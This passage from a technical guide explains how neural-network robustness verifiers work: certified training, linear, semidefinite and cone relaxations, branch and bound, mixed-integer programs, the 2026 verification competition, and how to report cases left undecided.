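For the example network with b = 1 and ε = 0.4, the adversarial margin over B is 0.2 and the interval bound is −0.6. With a weight of 0.25 on the interval bound and 0.75 on the adversarial margin, CC-IBP trains on a margin of 0. Raising the interval bound's weight from 0 to 1 moves the method continuously from adversarial training to pure interval training, a property that De Palma's paper calls expressivity.

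A margin of this kind can be positive when the worst-case margin is negative, for instance if the attack misses the worst perturbation and the weight on the bound is small. It is therefore not a proof of robustness, and the finished network needs a separate, sound verifier. These methods usually rely on complete verifiers that split the problem into cases, so their certified accuracies measure how many inputs such a verifier can prove robust. A single linear program would usually prove fewer.

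De Palma adds distillation. He first trains one network adversarially, then trains a second with CC-IBP while pulling its last hidden layer towards that of the first. On the CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 2/255, distillation raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%, averaged over six training runs. At ε = 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 54.13% to 55.18%, but the change in certified accuracy, from 34.89% to 35.05%, was well within the variation between runs.

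For comparison, Tjeng and colleagues verified networks trained on the dual bound in the late 2010s. Clean and certified accuracy were about 61% and 50% at 2/255, and about 27% and 22% at 8/255. These networks had different architectures, so not all of the progress since then comes from the training loss.

### What certifiability costs in clean accuracy

De Palma's experiment also provides a recent comparison of adversarial and certified training, because the two networks in each pair have the same architecture. The attack column shows the accuracy that remains under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 are collections of small photographs with many more classes than CIFAR-10.

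| Images and ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP with distillation | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP with distillation | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
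| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP with distillation | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Adversarial | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-IBP with distillation | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the adversarially trained network resists attack on almost three-quarters of the images, but a complete verifier with up to ten minutes per image could certify only about 1% of them. Certified training raises the certified share to 64.4% but lowers clean accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. At 8/255, the drop is 23 points. In all four pairs, the certified network is also somewhat weaker under attack, so its advantage here is only in what a verifier can prove.

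The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images because verifying the adversarial networks takes so long. The smaller sample explains why one figure is higher than the accuracy under attack on the full test set, and it also makes the figures rough. On ImageNet64, the distilled networks averaged 14.12% certified accuracy over De Palma's full evaluation, compared with 5.6% in the table.

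A single pair of accuracies can also mislead because most methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and researchers have usually reported results for one choice of it. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) instead compared whole Pareto fronts, the sets of configurations that no other tested configuration beats on one measure without being worse on the other. They tried 300 configurations of each method on each benchmark. The methods were plain interval training, SABR, MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP, which uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final margin.

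Better tuning changed the ranking of the methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6% in clean accuracy over its best earlier results. SABR was generally best there for high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front, with modest differences between them. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits there, since networks designed to limit how fast their scores can change do better on that benchmark.

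Some published figures are also too optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use for the final result. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. They then repeated the tuning on CIFAR-10 with separate validation images, and every resulting front was strictly worse.

The best training setting also depends on the verifier. As De Palma increased the strength of distillation on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at a lower strength with CROWN and interval arithmetic than with a complete verifier. Someone who plans to certify with a single relaxed bound should therefore tune the training against that bound, even if a different network would do better under a complete verifier.

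## What to do when the bound is not positive

If the bound for some rival is zero or negative, only that rival needs more work, since the proofs for the others stand. In the example network with b = 1 and ε = 0.4, C is settled and B is open: the LP bound is −0.2 and the worst-case margin is 0.2. These are the bounds that the usual next steps give for B, roughly in the order in which to try them:

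| Method | Bound on A − B | With b = 1, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | b − 3ε | −0.2 |
| Tighter pre-activation bounds | b − 3ε | −0.2 |
| Constraint linking both ReLUs | b − 2ε | 0.2 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | b − 2.41ε | 0.03 |
| Splitting the first ReLU only | b − 3ε | −0.2 |
| Splitting into three cases | b − 2ε | 0.2 |
| Mixed-integer program | b − 2ε | 0.2 |

### Try to break the prediction first

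Solving the linear program also gives the input at which it reached its minimum, and testing that input takes one run of the network. With ε = 0.6, the network scores a rival class above A at that input, so it is a counterexample and the search ends. With ε = 0.4, A still leads by 0.2, so the next step is a PGD attack. The attack should directly lower A's margin over the rival whose bound is not positive, and should use the linear program's input as one of its starting points.

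How long to keep attacking is a matter of judgement. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes one benchmark whose designers ran 100 steps of PGD from each of 1,000 starting points before they counted the attack on an image as failed. Another benchmark deliberately includes adversarial examples that PGD has trouble finding.

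An input that a search reports as a counterexample needs checking, because it may lie slightly outside the box. Suppose b = 1 and ε = 0.49999. The network is robust, with a worst-case margin of 0.00002, but a search that lets each coordinate exceed its limits by 0.0001 will return an input where B wins. Earlier competitions allowed such tolerances, so in principle one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both answers would count as correct. Since 2026 the input must satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it themselves. If the outputs fall short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. Outside a competition, the equivalent check is to clip the input to the box and run it through the deployed network.

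### Tighten the pre-activation bounds

If the attacks fail, the next possible cause to check is loose values of l and u. Tighter values raised the bound for class D from b − 3 to b. It is most useful to start with the earliest layer that has loose bounds, since its error carries into every later layer. Tightening takes up to two linear programs per unstable ReLU, or some gradient steps on the slopes. It stops helping once real inputs reach the bounds. For B they already do, since h1 = x1 + x2 equals 2ε at one corner of the square and −2ε at the opposite one, and h2 reaches the same two values at the other two corners.

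There is a way to get more out of this step, which is to assume that the prediction fails and look for a contradiction. Suppose that, with b = 1 and ε = 0.4, B ties with or beats A at some permitted input. Then z1 + z2 is at least 1 there. The triangles limit z1 + z2 to x1 + 0.8, so x1 must be at least 0.2, and only the strip from 0.2 to 0.4 can contain such an input. Inside the strip, both pre-activations lie between −0.2 and 0.8, where before they ranged from −0.8 to 0.8. The new upper edges are

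z ≤ 0.8h + 0.16

and together they limit z1 + z2 to 1.6x1 + 0.32, which is at most 0.96. That is less than 1, so no such input exists and the network is certified against B.

Repeating the step certifies this network at every ε below the exact limit of b/2, but it takes more rounds as ε approaches that limit. The ceiling on layerwise relaxations does not apply, because the assumed failure adds a constraint to the original program. The proof establishes only the sign of the margin, so the difference of 0.04 between 1 and 0.96 is not a lower bound on the margin over the whole square.

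Verifiers use this idea in practice. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, repeatedly shrinks a region that encloses all unsafe inputs. Shmuel and Katz include the unsafe output condition in the linear programs that tighten the bounds on neurons.

### Add constraints that link several neurons

What remains for B is the error from treating the two ReLUs separately. Their upper edges add up to x1 + 2ε, as if both could be at their worst for the same input. The inequality

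z1 + z2 ≤ x1 + ε

is valid and halves that constant. To prove it, take the four on-off patterns in turn. The difference z1 + z2 − x1 equals x1 if both ReLUs are on, x2 if only the first is on, −x2 if only the second is on, and −x1 if both are off. None of these can exceed ε. Since x1 is also at most ε, z1 + z2 is at most 2ε, and the LP bound rises at once from b − 3ε to the exact value b − 2ε.

The hard part in a large network is choosing which neurons to link. A layer with 100 unstable ReLUs contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Shmuel and Katz use constraints of the same form as the one above, in which each neuron has a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1 and at least two are nonzero. A pair has 4 combinations of coefficients, a group of three has 20 and a group of four has 72. For each combination, they compute a limit under every on-off pattern and keep the weakest, as in the proof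 for B.

To limit the work, they link only two or three neurons from one layer at a time, for at most ten rounds. They choose the neurons with a score adapted from rules for deciding where to split, because both tasks call for the neurons whose relaxation does most harm. They built the method into the verifier Marabou, where it replaces the first round of bounding only, since repeating it after every split would take too long. They then compared it with ordinary Marabou and with a version that links nearly all neurons in small groups. Each query asked about robustness at one image of a digit, with a time limit of 235 minutes on a two-core machine. The table gives the number of queries that each version settled, whether by a proof or by a counterexample:

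| Activations and network | Queries | No linked neurons | A selected few | Nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |

Linking a few neurons settled 99 more queries than linking none, but 65 of those were on a single network. Linking nearly all of them usually ran out of time, although it did best on the network with products and softmax. None of the networks is a plain ReLU classifier (leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, don't count), so the gain may be different on one. Ordinary Marabou was usually faster on easy queries, which is a reason to save linking for queries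 that simpler bounds leave open.

An older idea gets a similar effect by treating one neuron at a time. The triangle is the tightest relaxation that relates a ReLU's output only to its weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja et al., 2020) relates the output to the neuron's individual inputs. For the first ReLU of the example, this gives two inequalities, z1 ≤ x1 + ε and z1 ≤ x2 + ε, whose average is the triangle's upper edge. The second ReLU likewise satisfies z2 ≤ ε − x2. Adding this to z1 ≤ x2 + ε gives z1 + z2 ≤ 2ε, so the bound for B is again exact. A neuron with many inputs has exponentially many such inequalities, but a fast search can find the one that the current solution violates most, and the program needs only the inequalities found this way.

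### Semidefinite and second-order cone relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation links all the neurons through their products, whereas linear constraints link only a few at a time. Three conditions exactly describe a ReLU with input h and output z: z ≥ 0, z ≥ h and z(z − h) = 0. The third forces z to be either 0 or h, and it contains the products z² and zh. The relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable and arranges the new variables in a matrix. A matrix of true products would have rank one, but that condition is not convex, so the relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite. This means that the square of any weighted sum of the variables, computed from the matrix, is never negative.

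For B, adding the conditions z1² = z1h1 and z2² = z2h2 and rearranging gives

(z1 + z2 − x1)² + (z1 − z2 − x2)² = x1² + x2²

The right-hand side is at most 2ε², so z1 + z2 − x1 is at most √2·ε and z1 + z2 is at most about 2.41ε. The standard semidefinite program reaches exactly this value. It certifies the network at ε = 0.4 with a bound of 0.03, but it can't certify beyond ε ≈ 0.414, while the network is robust up to 0.5. One well-chosen linear constraint does better here, but the semidefinite program has the advantage that nobody has to choose a constraint by hand.

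The drawback is the size of the matrix. For a digit classifier with 784 pixels and 500 hidden units, it has 1,285 rows and about 826,000 different entries, and a single condition links them all. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, even with recent solvers and hardware. Such programs are also too slow to compute the pre-activation bounds of a deep network, so those bounds must come from a looser method.

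*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) starts from the triangle program and adds only some of the products, at most 32 per hidden layer. It favours unstable ReLUs with wide pre-activation intervals and a strong influence on the margin. A new variable stands for each product, and four linear inequalities bound it using the known ranges of the two factors. A further condition requires the square of this variable to be no larger than the product of the variables that stand for the two factors' squares. This is a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle much faster than a condition on the whole matrix.

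They tested the method on a digit classifier with 500 hidden units that had been trained on a gradient bound, the kind of network on which linear programs do very badly. At ε = 0.1 the results were:

| Method | Certified accuracy | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 12.31% | not given |
| Second-order cone | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Semidefinite | 86.15% | 328.98 |
| All three in turn, rival by rival | 86.15% | 70.61 |
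| The same with a faster semidefinite stage | 86.15% | 45.06 |

An attack put the upper limit at 90.00%. About 19 seconds of computation per image was enough to close more than half of the gap between the linear program and the semidefinite program, which took five and a half hours. On a small convolutional digit network at ε = 0.01, certified accuracy rose from zero with the linear program to 86.67% with the cone constraints.

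The comparison with α,β-CROWN, which splits ReLUs, is less decisive. On networks trained for certification, the cone method usually certified slightly more images, by at most 2.67 percentage points. The digit tests used 300 images, so one point is three images. α,β-CROWN had a limit of 120 seconds per property on an older graphics card with 12 GB of memory, and the cone method took about two and a half times as long on the colour photographs. The difference was clearer at a radius larger than the one used in training, where α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on two networks and the cone method finished. However, the cone method certified only 8.00% and 7.33% of the images on those networks, although attacks failed on more than 30%.

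Semidefinite constraints can go directly into bound propagation when the perturbations lie inside a ball. On an adversarially trained classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs at a radius of 32/255, Chiu and colleagues certified 39.5% of the images without splitting, in about 25 seconds each. β-CROWN, which does split, certified 12.5% in about 122 seconds each. Adding splitting to the semidefinite method raised its result to 49%, against an upper limit of 63.5% from PGD. The comparison with β-CROWN is good evidence that splitting cannot make up for a very loose relaxation, but balls suit the semidefinite method especially well, and the gains may be smaller for boxes.

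### Run the verifiers as a cascade

The last two rows of the table work because a positive bound from any sound method is enough to rule out a rival. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, run a linear program on every image and a semidefinite program only on the images the linear one fails to certify. If the fast method takes time T1 and certifies a share p of the images, and the slow one takes T2, the average time per image is T1 + (1 − p)T2. The cascade is faster than the slow method alone when T1 is less than pT2.

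In the main illustration, combining the linear program with the semidefinite relaxation cut the time from 156 to 72 minutes and raised certified accuracy from 22% to 36%. In theory accuracy should not have risen, because the semidefinite relaxation is the tighter of the two, but its solver failed to converge on some images. The linear program alone certified 14%, equal to the increase, so the two methods apparently certified almost entirely different images. A failure of the most powerful method in the list is therefore no reason to discard a proof from a weaker one.

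Running a computationally intensive method on rivals that are already settled is wasteful. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues report the bounds from a looser and a tighter semidefinite program for one image of an 8. The looser program settled eight of the nine rivals and narrowly missed the digit 2, with a bound of −0.036 in the sign convention used here. The tighter program raised that bound to 0.179. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues therefore move to tighter methods one rival at a time, and they stop working on the image as soon as the last method fails for any rival. Stopping there is sensible when the aim is to measure certified accuracy, but someone who cares about particular mistakes would need to test the remaining rivals too.

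### Split the unstable ReLUs

Branch and bound divides the perturbation set into cases until a relaxation can settle each one. It picks an unstable ReLU and splits the inputs into those for which it is off (h ≤ 0, z = 0) and those for which it is on (h ≥ 0, z = h). Both equations are exact, so this ReLU no longer needs the triangle relaxation. The smallest bound among the cases is a valid bound for the whole set. A case with a positive bound is finished, and the method splits the others again.

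For B, three cases are enough:

- **First ReLU off.** Only z2 remains, and its upper edge limits it to 2ε.
- **Both on.** B equals 2x1, which is at most 2ε.
- **First on, second off.** B equals x1 + x2, which is at most 2ε.

Each case gives b − 2ε, so the bound is exact. The second ReLU is still unstable in the first case, but that case needs no further split because the upper edge of the ReLU's relaxation touches its true graph at the point where the linear program reaches its minimum.

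Splitting only the first ReLU does not improve the bound. With that ReLU on, z1 equals x1 + x2, but the triangle for the second still allows z2 to reach (x1 − x2)/2 + ε. At the corner (ε, ε), z1 + z2 can therefore still reach 3ε, the same as before. All the error at that corner came from the second ReLU, whose pre-activation is 0 there. Recomputing l and u for the half-square doesn't help either, since h2 still runs from −2ε to 2ε. By symmetry, splitting only the second ReLU leaves the same error at (ε, −ε). The choice of ReLU therefore matters, and a split that doesn't improve the bound may still be needed before a later split can.

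If the network is vulnerable, the same search proves it. With ε = 0.6, the case with both ReLUs on has a bound of −0.2. That case has no relaxed ReLUs left, so the linear program's minimum, at x1 = 0.6, is a real adversarial example.

Most leading tools use propagation on a graphics card to bound many cases at once. β-CROWN assigns a separate dual weight to the inequality that defines each case (h ≤ 0 or h ≥ 0) and tunes that weight together with the slopes. α,β-CROWN can also combine case splitting with linking constraints, which are called cutting planes in this setting.

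A verifier can split the input instead of the ReLUs. Cutting the example square in half at x2 = 0 narrows the pre-activation intervals in both halves and raises the bound from b − 3ε to about b − 2.67ε. Further cuts bring the bound closer to the exact value. Halving every coordinate once makes 32 boxes for a network with five inputs but 2⁷⁸⁴ for a digit image, so input splitting suits controllers with few inputs better than image classifiers. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

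Splitting is limited because the number of cases can double with every split. As ε grows, more ReLUs become unstable and each case starts from a looser bound. Chiu and colleagues note that splitting then becomes much less effective. The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. Relusplitter, a program that generates test problems, makes a property harder to verify by rewriting the network so that some stable ReLUs become unstable while the function stays the same.

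Ladner and colleagues report that, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, the α,β-CROWN search ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 cases across six networks trained to be certifiable. Those cases used about 35 days of computing. The share of cases that timed out ranged from 1.3% at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 to 14.3% for a wide network at ε = 2/255.

Cone constraints that take a few seconds can reasonably be tried before splitting, but a semidefinite program that takes hours should usually come after it. The exception is a small network with so many unstable ReLUs that splitting is hopeless, such as the one trained on a gradient bound.

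### Solve the mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program states the original problem exactly by giving each unstable ReLU a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ h − l(1 − δ)

With δ = 0 these inequalities force z to be 0, and with δ = 1 they force z to equal h. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it gives the triangle again. A general-purpose solver therefore starts from the LP bound, then does the splitting and adds cutting planes itself.

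For B it returns b − 2ε, the worst-case margin itself. The constraints contain l and u, so tightening these bounds first also tightens every relaxed program in the search. α,β-CROWN uses this method for smaller networks, with pre-activation bounds from α-CROWN. The running time depends heavily on the number of unstable ReLUs, which helps explain why Tjeng and colleagues verified the network trained on the bound much faster than the adversarially trained one. The solver can stop once it has determined the sign of the margin, unless someone also wants to measure the relaxation gap.

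### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools on 30 benchmarks containing 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN came first again. Vibecheck, a new tool, came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Much like the established tools, it combines bound propagation, tuned slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics card. PyRAT came third, and NeuralSAT, which uses a search method from logic solvers, came fourth.

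SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them succeeds. It came ninth, ahead of four other tools, partly because it attempted every benchmark while some others attempted only about a dozen. The result still suggests that attacks and a tuned linear bound are worth trying before anything more elaborate.

These benchmarks give an idea of the sizes involved:

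| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | about 20 minutes |

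The table lists the problems set, whether or not they were solved. Network size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems alter a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs with narrow intervals, while others alter every pixel. The vision transformers are much smaller, but their designers kept only images that neither PGD nor a CROWN-style bound could settle, so these problems call for the later steps described here. The designers also had to use fewer layers and attention heads than usual to make verification feasible.

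### Reporting an undecided case

If time runs out, the result is "undecided at this ε with this method and time limit". Reporting it as "not robust" would be wrong. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues explain that a bound may fail because of the relaxation, yet their algorithm classifies an input as non-robust when every verifier fails, which will mislead readers who see only that label. The competition's scoring rightly penalizes wrong answers but not undecided ones: a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none and a wrong answer loses 150.

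A useful report gives an interval for each open rival, from the best proven lower bound on the margin to the smallest margin found at any permitted input. If the work on the example had stopped after the linear program and the attack, the report would state that C cannot overtake A at ε = 0.4, that the smallest margin over B lies between −0.2 and 0.2, that the prediction is proved robust for every ε below 0.33, and that no adversarial example is known at 0.4. The report should also name the verifier and its version, the hardware, the time limit and the strength of the attack, since any of these could change the outcome.

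Some tools return answers that look like proofs but are weaker. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and may report that a property is true if the sampled range contains no violation, which its developer acknowledges is unsound. For large networks, NNV offers a method whose guarantee holds only with a stated probability. A report can include such results, but the verdict remains undecided.

Reports of certified accuracy on a test set should include the share of undecided cases. For example, Ladner and colleagues describe two networks tested on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The standard network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of cases timing out, and the wider one has 60.28%, with 14.33% timing out. With unlimited time, the certified accuracies could be as high as 72.62% and 74.61%, so these results do not show which network is more robust.

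A user who needs a definite answer at the original ε can either allow more time, or retrain the network and repeat the whole procedure with the new weights. Until then, the user can use the prediction only where an unproved one would be acceptable.
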